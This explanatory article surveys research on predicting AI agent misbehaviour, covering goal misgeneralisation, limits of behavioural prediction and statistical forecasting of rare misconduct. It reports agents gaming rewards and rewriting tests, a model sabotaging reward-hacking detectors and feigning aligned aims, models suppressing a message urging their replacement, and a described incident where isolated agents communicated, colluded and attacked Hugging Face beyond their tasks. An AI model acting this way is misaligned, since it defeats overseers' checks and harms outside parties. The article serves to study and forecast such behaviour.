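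In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to infer any general effect of scale from the hacking rates of different models, because such models also differ in training, prompts, architecture and tasks. They also warn against combining different kinds of exploitation into one rate. A study should report, among other things, whether the model could see the tests, how many independent runs there were, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed.

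The most useful data for predicting how reward exploitation changes with model size would come from many sizes of one model family, all trained in the same way and with the same loopholes. The size comparison by Beigi and colleagues comes closest, but it has too few sizes to show the shape of the curve.

### How exploits distort measures of ability

Exploitation also makes it harder to measure what an agent can do. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Researchers fit a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths and find where it crosses 50 percent. Thaman points out that an earlier study of performance on long tasks had no check for exploits, so an agent that cheated successfully would have scored higher.

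Even when researchers detect exploits, they have to decide how to count them. In 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours, an agent might succeed honestly 40 times, cheat 30 times and fail 30 times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 57 percent if the researchers leave out the attempts where it cheated. The agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore below 16 hours by the first method and above 16 hours by the other two.

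In June 2026, METR, which measures the time horizons of leading models, estimated that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

An agent that exploits a task may or may not be able to solve it honestly. After Thaman removed the file of precomputed answers, o3 solved the log task honestly, so counting its exploit as a failure would underestimate its ability. Counting R1-Zero's made-up results as a success could overestimate its ability, because they don't show that it could have trained the model. Repeating the task with the loophole closed is a better test of ability, but only for loopholes that the researchers have noticed.

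Whether cheating counts as failure or success also affects forecasts. If an older model never cheats and has a time horizon of 4 hours, and a newer one has a horizon of 8 hours when cheating counts as failure and 32 hours when it counts as success, the horizon has doubled either once or three times. Extending these trends to the next model would give a horizon of 16 hours in the first case and 256 hours in the second.

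## Predicting which goal an agent pursues in new situations

An agent can earn the same reward throughout training by pursuing either of two goals that require different actions in new situations. The training score then can't show which goal the agent has learned, no matter how large the training run is or how well a scaling curve fits the scores. In small games, researchers have found changes to training that make an agent more likely to learn the intended goal. For more capable agents, researchers disagree about whether to expect a few broad goals, a collection of narrow habits, or failures that serve no goal.

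### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. In those levels, heading for the coin and heading for the end earn the same reward.

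The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The success rate can hide this failure. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. An agent often touches the coin by accident because it lies on the way, so the success rate means little without a baseline.

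Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2 percent of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and more randomisation helped further. The 100,000 different levels in the first experiment hadn't helped, because the coin was at the end in all of them.

Randomising the coin's position in 2 percent of training levels would barely lower the training score of an agent that ignores the coin. Suppose such an agent is otherwise perfect and touches the coin by accident in 55.5 percent of the randomised levels. It would still score 98 + 2 × 0.555, or 99.1 percent of what a coin-seeking agent scores. Ordinary variation between runs could hide that difference, although the two agents would behave very differently if the coin were always placed randomly.

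In other games, a little variety wasn't enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that the corner was still a good guess in every training maze, whereas in the randomised CoinRun levels the coin's position was unrelated to the end of the level.

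Sometimes nothing in training favours either goal. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the choice must have come from built-in preferences, called inductive biases, in the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or come up more often.

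Keys became a substitute goal in a game where the agent needed a key to open each chest and earned reward only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

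### When the reward is correct

In all these games, the designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses this to distinguish the failure from reward hacking, in which the reward gives the agent incorrect feedback. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct but consistent with more than one goal.

A forecaster can often tell a misspecified reward from a misgeneralised goal by applying the training reward to the new behaviour. If an agent rewrites software tests so that they pass, it still gets a high reward, which means the reward was misspecified. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, so its goal has misgeneralised.

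Shah and colleagues say an agent's goal has misgeneralised if, in a new situation, the agent could do the intended task, at least after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. This definition concerns only behaviour, so the agent doesn't need to have a goal represented anywhere in its network.

In their main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a second player often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this player with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its negative reward. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

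Agents can also run into new situations by acting for longer than they did in training. In another game, the agent earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster hit it. Shields gave no reward but destroyed monsters. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. In the longer test, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost the same as one trained on 200-step episodes.

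An agent can also enter a new situation by becoming more capable. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always earned it more reward, so its steady early improvement gave no warning of what happened later. Once it was good enough to clear the forest, it did so, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing.

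Shah and colleagues don't claim to predict which goal an agent will learn. They note that larger models and more data often make systems more robust, but they leave open how goal misgeneralisation changes with scale.

### What past behaviour can prove

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its choices, because those choices also depend on the agent's beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can prove from behaviour alone. They assume the agent acts as if it had a model of cause and effect, and that it picks the action with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume the model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment. The observer sees the situations, actions and results there, but not the model.

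The worked example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. Some patients have blood pressure at level 1 and the rest at level 0. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works. It now has to treat patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1.

The table shows two models the AI might have. Patients fall into five equally common types, and nobody can see which type a patient is.

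| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug | What works with the drug, model 1 | What works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen. In model 1, treatment A helps 20 percent of patients who take the drug and B helps 80 percent, so the AI chooses B. In model 2, A helps 80 percent and B helps 40 percent, so it chooses A.

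The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was at level 1 anyway. They can disagree about the other 60 percent of patients, because nobody has seen those patients at level 1. The lowest possible advantage of B over A is therefore

$$\Delta_{\min} = P_B(\text{level 1, success}) - P_A(\text{level 1, success}) - P(\text{level 0})$$

Here the lowest value is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the highest is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. With no data, the range would be from −1 to 1, so the behaviour narrows it. But the range still includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

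The prediction becomes possible if the new situation was common in training. Suppose 90 percent of patients had been at level 1, and B had helped 60 percent of all patients while they were at that level, compared with 30 percent for A. B's advantage would then be at least 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the AI would have to choose B.

Seeing the agent in several environments can also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if an observer knows that something will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any action.

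The guarantee is weaker when the AI's goal is unknown. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the real measure in at least 90 percent of successful cases, the guaranteed minimum for B falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the AI's idea of health has no connection to the real measure, the minimum falls to −1, and the behaviour cannot be used to predict the choice.

These bounds are worst cases over every model that fits the data, and training may produce some of those models far more often than others. The proofs apply to forecasts based on behaviour alone, so a forecaster who also understood the network's inductive biases, or could examine the network itself, might predict much more than the bounds allow.

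### Why many tasks might produce broad goals

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make predictions about the goals of much more capable agents. They expect language models that developers train with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks to learn broad goals, which still apply over long periods, at large scales and in unfamiliar situations. Their argument goes like this:

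1. Agents will increasingly choose actions by predicting which ones lead to outcomes they favour.
2. Those outcomes will be defined by general concepts, so the goals will carry over to situations far from training.
3. Some of the goals will differ from what people intended.
4. Almost any broad goal is easier to achieve with more resources and by continuing to operate.

Agents will probably plan more, because planning makes good use of limited data and helps with long tasks. As evidence for this, some networks have learned to plan routes or predict the results of their actions without a built-in planning component. How far existing systems plan in this way is an open question.

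The main example cited for broad goals is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French. This may be because training favours simple goals, and "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". The goal did extend beyond the training tasks, but it was the intended goal, and going from English to French is a small step compared with going from short tasks to years of independent work.

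Training on more kinds of task has mixed effects on the third premise. It removes accidental links, such as the one between the coin and the end of the level, but the links that survive hold in almost every task. Many tasks require resources, for instance, so training could repeatedly reward acquiring them until the agent pursues them for their own sake, much as the agent with the chests came to pursue keys. An agent could also come to pursue a high recorded score, which by definition accompanies reward in every task.

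Ngo and colleagues explain the fourth premise with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead. The robot has a reason to keep running, but only until the coffee arrives. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as maximising revenue, would always have a reason to keep running. A theorem also shows that, in a wide class of environments, the best policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to move towards states that are valuable under many different rewards. But developers don't choose rewards at random, so the theorem doesn't show how likely a particular trained agent is to seek resources.

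If all four premises are true, training scores become even less informative. An agent that understood its training could behave well because a high score would make people more likely to deploy it and less likely to change its goals. Its score would match that of an agent with the intended goal.

### Habits instead of goals

Some researchers hold a different view, called shard theory. It says that reward makes the network more likely to repeat, in similar situations, whatever it did shortly before the reward. An agent trained on many tasks would then have many habits triggered by familiar cues, and might have no overall goal. Training it on more tasks would add more habits without necessarily giving it a broader goal.

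The CoinRun agents provide some evidence for this. Each has an actor that picks moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and that a visible coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there, moving away from the place its critic rated highest. "Move right" therefore describes the actor but not the critic, whose estimates fit "get to the wall" instead.

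The agent with the chests also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display, which is hard to explain as a plan. And when Cheng and colleagues trained language models on mathematics, the change in behaviour looked like a stronger preference for strategies that had worked before.

These results may not carry over to more capable agents. The CoinRun agents had no memory and little need to plan, and they don't use the critic to choose moves after training. Ngo and colleagues also accept that an agent may learn several conflicting goals, as people do, but they don't find this very reassuring. Suppose an agent has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, a search through many ways of making money will probably find some that exploit the difference.

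Researchers can compare the two views by taking away an agent's usual method. An agent with a goal should look for another way to reach the same outcome, while an agent with only a habit should repeat the old actions or do something unrelated.

### Do failures become more random?

Perhaps a capable agent's mistakes won't serve any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving language models the same question or task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into two parts:

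$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

Their tests included science questions, general knowledge, questions about AI safety and repairs to real software. In all of them, the models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This wasn't only because harder questions need more reasoning. Long attempts at a question were more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, even though they were about as accurate.

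Model size had a less consistent effect. In a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably.

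Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on long, difficult tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This matters for forecasting because inconsistent errors are easier to reduce. When several answers were averaged, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. But agents usually can't use this method for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

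Incoherence doesn't measure directly how goal-directed an agent is. For software repairs, the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed. Suppose there is one test, and the agent passes it with probability *p*. Then

$$\text{error} = 1-p, \qquad \text{bias}^2 = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)$$

so incoherence is equal to *p*. An agent that always fails has an incoherence of 0, even if it fails because it can't program and not because it has a wrong goal. An agent that passes 95 percent of the time has an incoherence of 0.95. With many tests, the average pass rate no longer fixes the result. Passing the same half every time gives 0, and passing a random half gives 0.5.

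An agent with a steady goal can also look incoherent, because the measure depends on the target that researchers compare its behaviour with. In the randomised CoinRun levels, the agent always headed for the end of the level, and only the position of the coin varied. It got the coin 59 percent of the time, so if the levels count as repeated attempts at one task, its incoherence is 0.59.

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they don't think the models' training rewards were seriously flawed for those tasks. If the reward is flawed, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would follow the wrong objective more accurately. They also leave open-ended goals mostly unmeasured. Their results are therefore better evidence about mistakes on well-defined tasks than about the agents that worry Ngo and colleagues.

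### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens after a model learns to exploit a flawed reward. They gave a pre-trained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked.

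The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of other misconduct. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, and in some tests pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

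Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating in the first place.

The researchers also added a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. Their explanation is that the model had learned from its original training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat weakened the association.

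In this case, similar behaviour in training led to different behaviour elsewhere. A forecaster who knew the reward and even the rate of cheating would still have needed to know how the prompt described the cheating. The experiment also gives some support to both views of what agents learn. Narrow programming habits wouldn't explain why the misconduct spread far beyond programming, but the effect of safety training on it depended on the context. Since the researchers taught the model about the cheats and selected tasks that allowed them, the results don't show how often misconduct would spread this way in ordinary training.

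### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

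Each agent had to attack a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be used that way. Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

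The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

Their belief was false. METR understands that OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the flags would have been accepted. An agent with the same goal and a correct belief could have submitted its flag and stopped. To predict what the agents would do, an observer would have needed to know what they believed about the scorer, as well as that they were trying to get a passing score.

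The case is good evidence that agents can pursue an unintended outcome coherently over several days. The task was impossible for many of them, and instead of repeating failed attempts, they divided up the work and tried several other routes to a passing score. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so they had not simply misunderstood their instructions.

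Pursuing a passing score doesn't explain everything the agents did, though. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the group. The version of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, describes an agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

The incident provides much less support for the idea that training produces open-ended goals, because a passing score is a goal that an agent can finish. The agents sought information and one another's help because these seemed useful for passing the test. This fits the fourth premise of Ngo and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't show that the agents wanted resources or continued operation for anything beyond the test.

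It is also unclear whether the fault lay in the reward or in how the agents generalised from it. If earlier training had rewarded fooling a scorer, the agents were repeating behaviour that had been rewarded. But training may have rewarded only honest solutions, in which case the agents had learned to pursue a passing score rather than do the task as the designers wanted. METR's investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for a fuller inquiry, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether it had appeared suddenly.

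The numbers don't give the probability that a single agent would do the same. The 700 attackers were 58 percent of the agents that communicated, but at most 3.5 percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most of the others may never have found the messages. The agents that did find them were influenced by what they read, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active. The 700 decisions to join were therefore not independent tests of what such an agent tends to do.

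## Forecasting behaviour before a larger run

Before a large training run, a laboratory would most like to know how often the finished agent will misbehave. Researchers have tested only parts of such a forecast. They can estimate how the risk of a rare behaviour grows as people use the same model more, and can predict better than chance whether a set of training examples will make a language model misbehave. Neither test involved a larger reinforcement learning run. The other steps below are reasonable practice borrowed from statistics and safety engineering.

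| Step | Choice | Usual error | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the behaviour as an event that someone can count | What counts as one occurrence | Using a word such as "cheating" that covers different acts | Reasonable practice |
| 2. Count the opportunities | What to divide by | Including attempts in which the behaviour was impossible | Reasonable practice |
| 3. Measure several model sizes and checkpoints (saved versions from during training) | Which sizes, checkpoints and situations | Testing one finished model in one situation | Tested for scores, but not for misconduct in a larger reinforcement learning run |
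| 4. Write down a forecast with a range | Which trend to extend | Giving a range that covers only counting error | Tested for more uses of one model and for supervised fine-tuning |
| 5. Set the result that would stop the run | How much misconduct is tolerable | Choosing the limit after seeing the results | Reasonable practice, with a few trials of the monitoring it needs |
| 6. Score the forecast | Which scoring rule | Remembering only the successes | Standard in other kinds of forecasting |

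### What to count

Suppose a laboratory wants to predict how often a larger software agent will rewrite tests to make them pass. It could count the cases where the agent changes a test file when the task didn't ask for it, then submits its work. That description is specific enough for two people to agree on most cases, whereas "the agent cheats" is too vague to count.

Large experiments usually need a language model to count how often a behaviour occurs. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) gave their model judges a description of one specific act for each test, such as suppressing a particular message. They revised the instructions until they rarely disagreed with the judges.

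Even a good judge can greatly overestimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. If the agent rewrites tests in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, 100,000 attempts contain 100 real cases. A judge that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 200 of the other attempts will add about 500 false positives, making the estimated rate about six times too high. Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the flagged attempts to correct the estimate.

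How often an agent edits the tests also depends on how often it has the opportunity. If it can edit them in only a tenth of its tasks, 20 edits in 10,000 attempts is a rate of 0.2 percent per attempt but 2 percent per opportunity. A forecaster who uses the 0.2 percent figure will underestimate the rate by a factor of ten if the larger run lets the agent edit the tests in every task.

### What a clean test can show

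If a behaviour has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials with no occurrence, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.3 percent, so the results are compatible with about 3,000 occurrences in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials with no occurrence.

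Tests will probably miss many behaviours that appear later. If a behaviour occurs at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 trials has about a 90 percent chance of finding no cases, although a million uses would produce about 100.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If 1,000 trials consist of 10 tasks with 100 attempts each, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, there are only 10 independent trials. The upper bound on the share of tasks that trigger the behaviour is then 26 percent.

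The bound also applies only to the tested model and to situations like those in the test. It does not cover a larger model, which may go through a phase transition.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A model that refuses a request once might comply if someone asked 10,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many responses or, with less compute, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful response. Even when a thousand trials produce no failures, the elicitation probabilities of the requests tested show how close the model came to failing.

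Much of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest in their sample and fit a curve to them. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one request in *n* reaches, the curve is

$$-\ln Q(n) = A\,n^{-c}$$

where *A* and *c* are fitted constants. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

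In a hypothetical example, a developer tests 1,000 requests. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). The exponent goes from −6 to −5, so its size shrinks by a sixth for every tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
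| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | Predicted |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Predicted |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 | Predicted |

Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of 10.

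Underestimating the risk is more dangerous here than overestimating it. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell-shaped curve to the whole sample instead of its riskiest part, did so 72 percent of the time.

The risk can be high even if no request is especially dangerous. With one response to each of *n* requests, the chance of at least one failure is

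$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

so 100,000 requests with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of this total risk from 1,000 requests were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average.

They also tried the method on something closer to an agent's behaviour. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In cases where no instructions in the small sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, the predicted highest probability of that answer was off by 0.14 on average. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would do.

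The study covers increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of requests. Both samples came from the same source, so the tests don't cover people who change their requests after seeing what works. More importantly for a laboratory planning a larger training run, the model stayed the same, so the method predicts the effects of using a model more but not of training it more.

The method also takes a lot of compute when agent tasks are long. A laboratory would need more than 100,000 attempts at the same task to detect a probability of 1 in 100,000 by repetition. Jones and colleagues suggest saving compute by dropping requests that early samples show to be low-risk.

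### Which situations to test

Rates of misconduct depend on the situation, so a forecast also needs to cover the situations in which the larger agent will work. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, measured rates of misconduct, which they call unsanctioned behaviour, for 23 language models in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, an assistant screening a chief executive's messages could suppress one that recommended the company stop using the AI.

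The researchers independently varied 12 features of each setting and collected 628,653 samples. Six features were strategic, meaning they affected whether misconduct would help an AI achieve its aims. These included a threat to replace the AI and a conflict between its goal and people's goals. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text, did not affect this.

The statistical model multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a fixed factor for each feature. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, and a rate of 33 percent to 50 percent. If three features that each double the odds are absent from a laboratory's tests but present in use, a rate of 0.1 percent in testing will become about 0.8 percent in use.

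The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to misbehave and telling it how independently to act. In 92 percent of the cases where goals or goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased misconduct. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, though this feature was also described more subtly than the others.

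Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour, and the balance didn't clearly change in more capable models. The most consistent trend was a stronger reaction to goal conflicts in more capable models, though individual models differed widely. Irrelevant text increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. A forecaster therefore can't assume a feature will have the same effect in another model family.

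The relative effects are more useful than the absolute rates, because the test settings were unusual and built to bring out misconduct. In the first versions, the researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they changed the settings until some appeared. If they had made these changes only in versions with a threat, for example, removing the threat would probably have reduced misconduct even if the models weren't reacting to the threat itself. To guard against this, they tried each change on random combinations of features and models.

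Some models also noticed that they were being tested, especially the Claude 4.5 models. Test recognition can distort a trend as well as a single rate. Suppose agents misbehave in 1 percent of opportunities when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. If a small agent recognises 10 percent of tests and a large one recognises 80 percent, the measured rate falls from 0.9 to 0.2 percent, although both behave the same in real use. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

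### From several sizes to a forecast

Once the laboratory has fixed the event and situations, it can measure how often the event occurs in a family of models of different sizes, all trained the same way. Here is an invented example with 2,000 opportunities to rewrite tests at each size.

| Parameters | Occurrences | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | 6 | 0.3% |
| 16 billion | 18 | 0.9% |
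| 64 billion | Not yet trained | Forecast of 2.7% |

The rate triples with every fourfold increase in size, which gives the forecast of 2.7 percent. But the counts are small, so even if the trend is exactly right and the occurrences are independent, the 95 percent range for the largest model's underlying rate is about 1 to 7 percent.

That range accounts only for sampling error. Different seeds may also produce different agents, the trend may change at larger scale, and the larger model may find an exploit that no smaller one could use. A forecaster can assign a probability to each of these, such as a 10 percent chance that the larger agent uses a new exploit, but there is little evidence to base them on.

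Behaviour across checkpoints is a second trend to track, because an exploit may start late in a run that showed none halfway through. Checkpoints can also reveal an exploit before it becomes common, as when models' scores on complete programming tests fell while their scores on incomplete ones kept rising. Forecasts should specify a checkpoint, since a larger model may reach the same stage in fewer steps.

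### Predicting misbehaviour from training data

Fine-tuning a language model on examples with a narrow flaw, such as bad advice in one subject, can make it misbehave more widely. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasters could predict this before training. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples.

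Each question specifies a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or flattery. The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the dataset will significantly increase that failure. The more than 5,000 questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. To find the right answers, Chen and colleagues trained the models and tested them with 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure.

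The final test used the five most capable models, which had been held back for it, and datasets that the forecasters had not trained on. One measure was AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure appeared than to a random case where it didn't.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
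| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| A language model trained on the forecasting questions | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four measurements | 0.785 |
| A simple statistical model using the same four measurements | 0.801 |

The statistical model uses four measurements. Two are how often this type of failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already fails in this way. For the other two, a language model reads the new dataset and estimates how strongly it encourages this type of failure and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour in general. The statistical model relies mostly on the last of these.

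The method's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134 (lower is better). The failure appeared in about 22 percent of the test cases, so a forecaster who knew this and always answered 22 percent would have scored 0.17. The method's error was about a fifth lower, which is a real improvement but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one training run.

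Chen and colleagues also tried using weaker models as a guide. They showed leading language models what had happened when weaker models trained on the same dataset, and separately took a majority vote of the 12 models outside the test set. The statistical model beat both methods without seeing any results from the new dataset. Weaker models may still be a useful guide, because a majority vote ignores the size of each effect, and language models made poorly calibrated forecasts even when given the four useful measurements. The models also came from several families, so the comparison differs from measuring several sizes of one model.

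Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset. Models trained on the filtered data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but in longer simulated conversations with one of the models, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

Reinforcement learning would be harder to forecast than supervised fine-tuning, because the agent produces its own training data. A forecaster can read everything a model will imitate in supervised fine-tuning, but before a reinforcement learning run has only the tasks, the reward and the starting model. Small details of these can matter, such as the line in Anthropic's training prompt that gave the model permission to cheat.

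To show that the method works for reinforcement learning, researchers would have to record forecasts before training a set of agents, including some larger than any used to make the forecasts. They would need to train each agent with several seeds and measure what the agents do in long tasks rather than how they answer questions. The forecasts should also be more accurate than assuming that the larger agent will misbehave as often as the previous one. Chen and colleagues leave reinforcement learning, including forecasts from early checkpoints, to future work.

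### Deciding when to stop

A stopping limit should depend on how much harm the laboratory can accept. If the software company in the example can tolerate test rewriting in up to 2 percent of opportunities, the forecast of 2.7 percent is a reason to change the training before the run starts. A result outside the forecast range is a separate warning, even if the rate is tolerable, because it means the forecaster has misunderstood something.

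The tests at each checkpoint need to be large enough to enforce the limit. If a test gives an agent 100 opportunities to misbehave and the limit is 2 percent, an agent that misbehaves 5 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of passing. Frequent checks also create false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. A laboratory that expects many false alarms may be tempted to ignore a real one, so it should decide beforehand who will investigate an alarm and how long the run may continue during the investigation.

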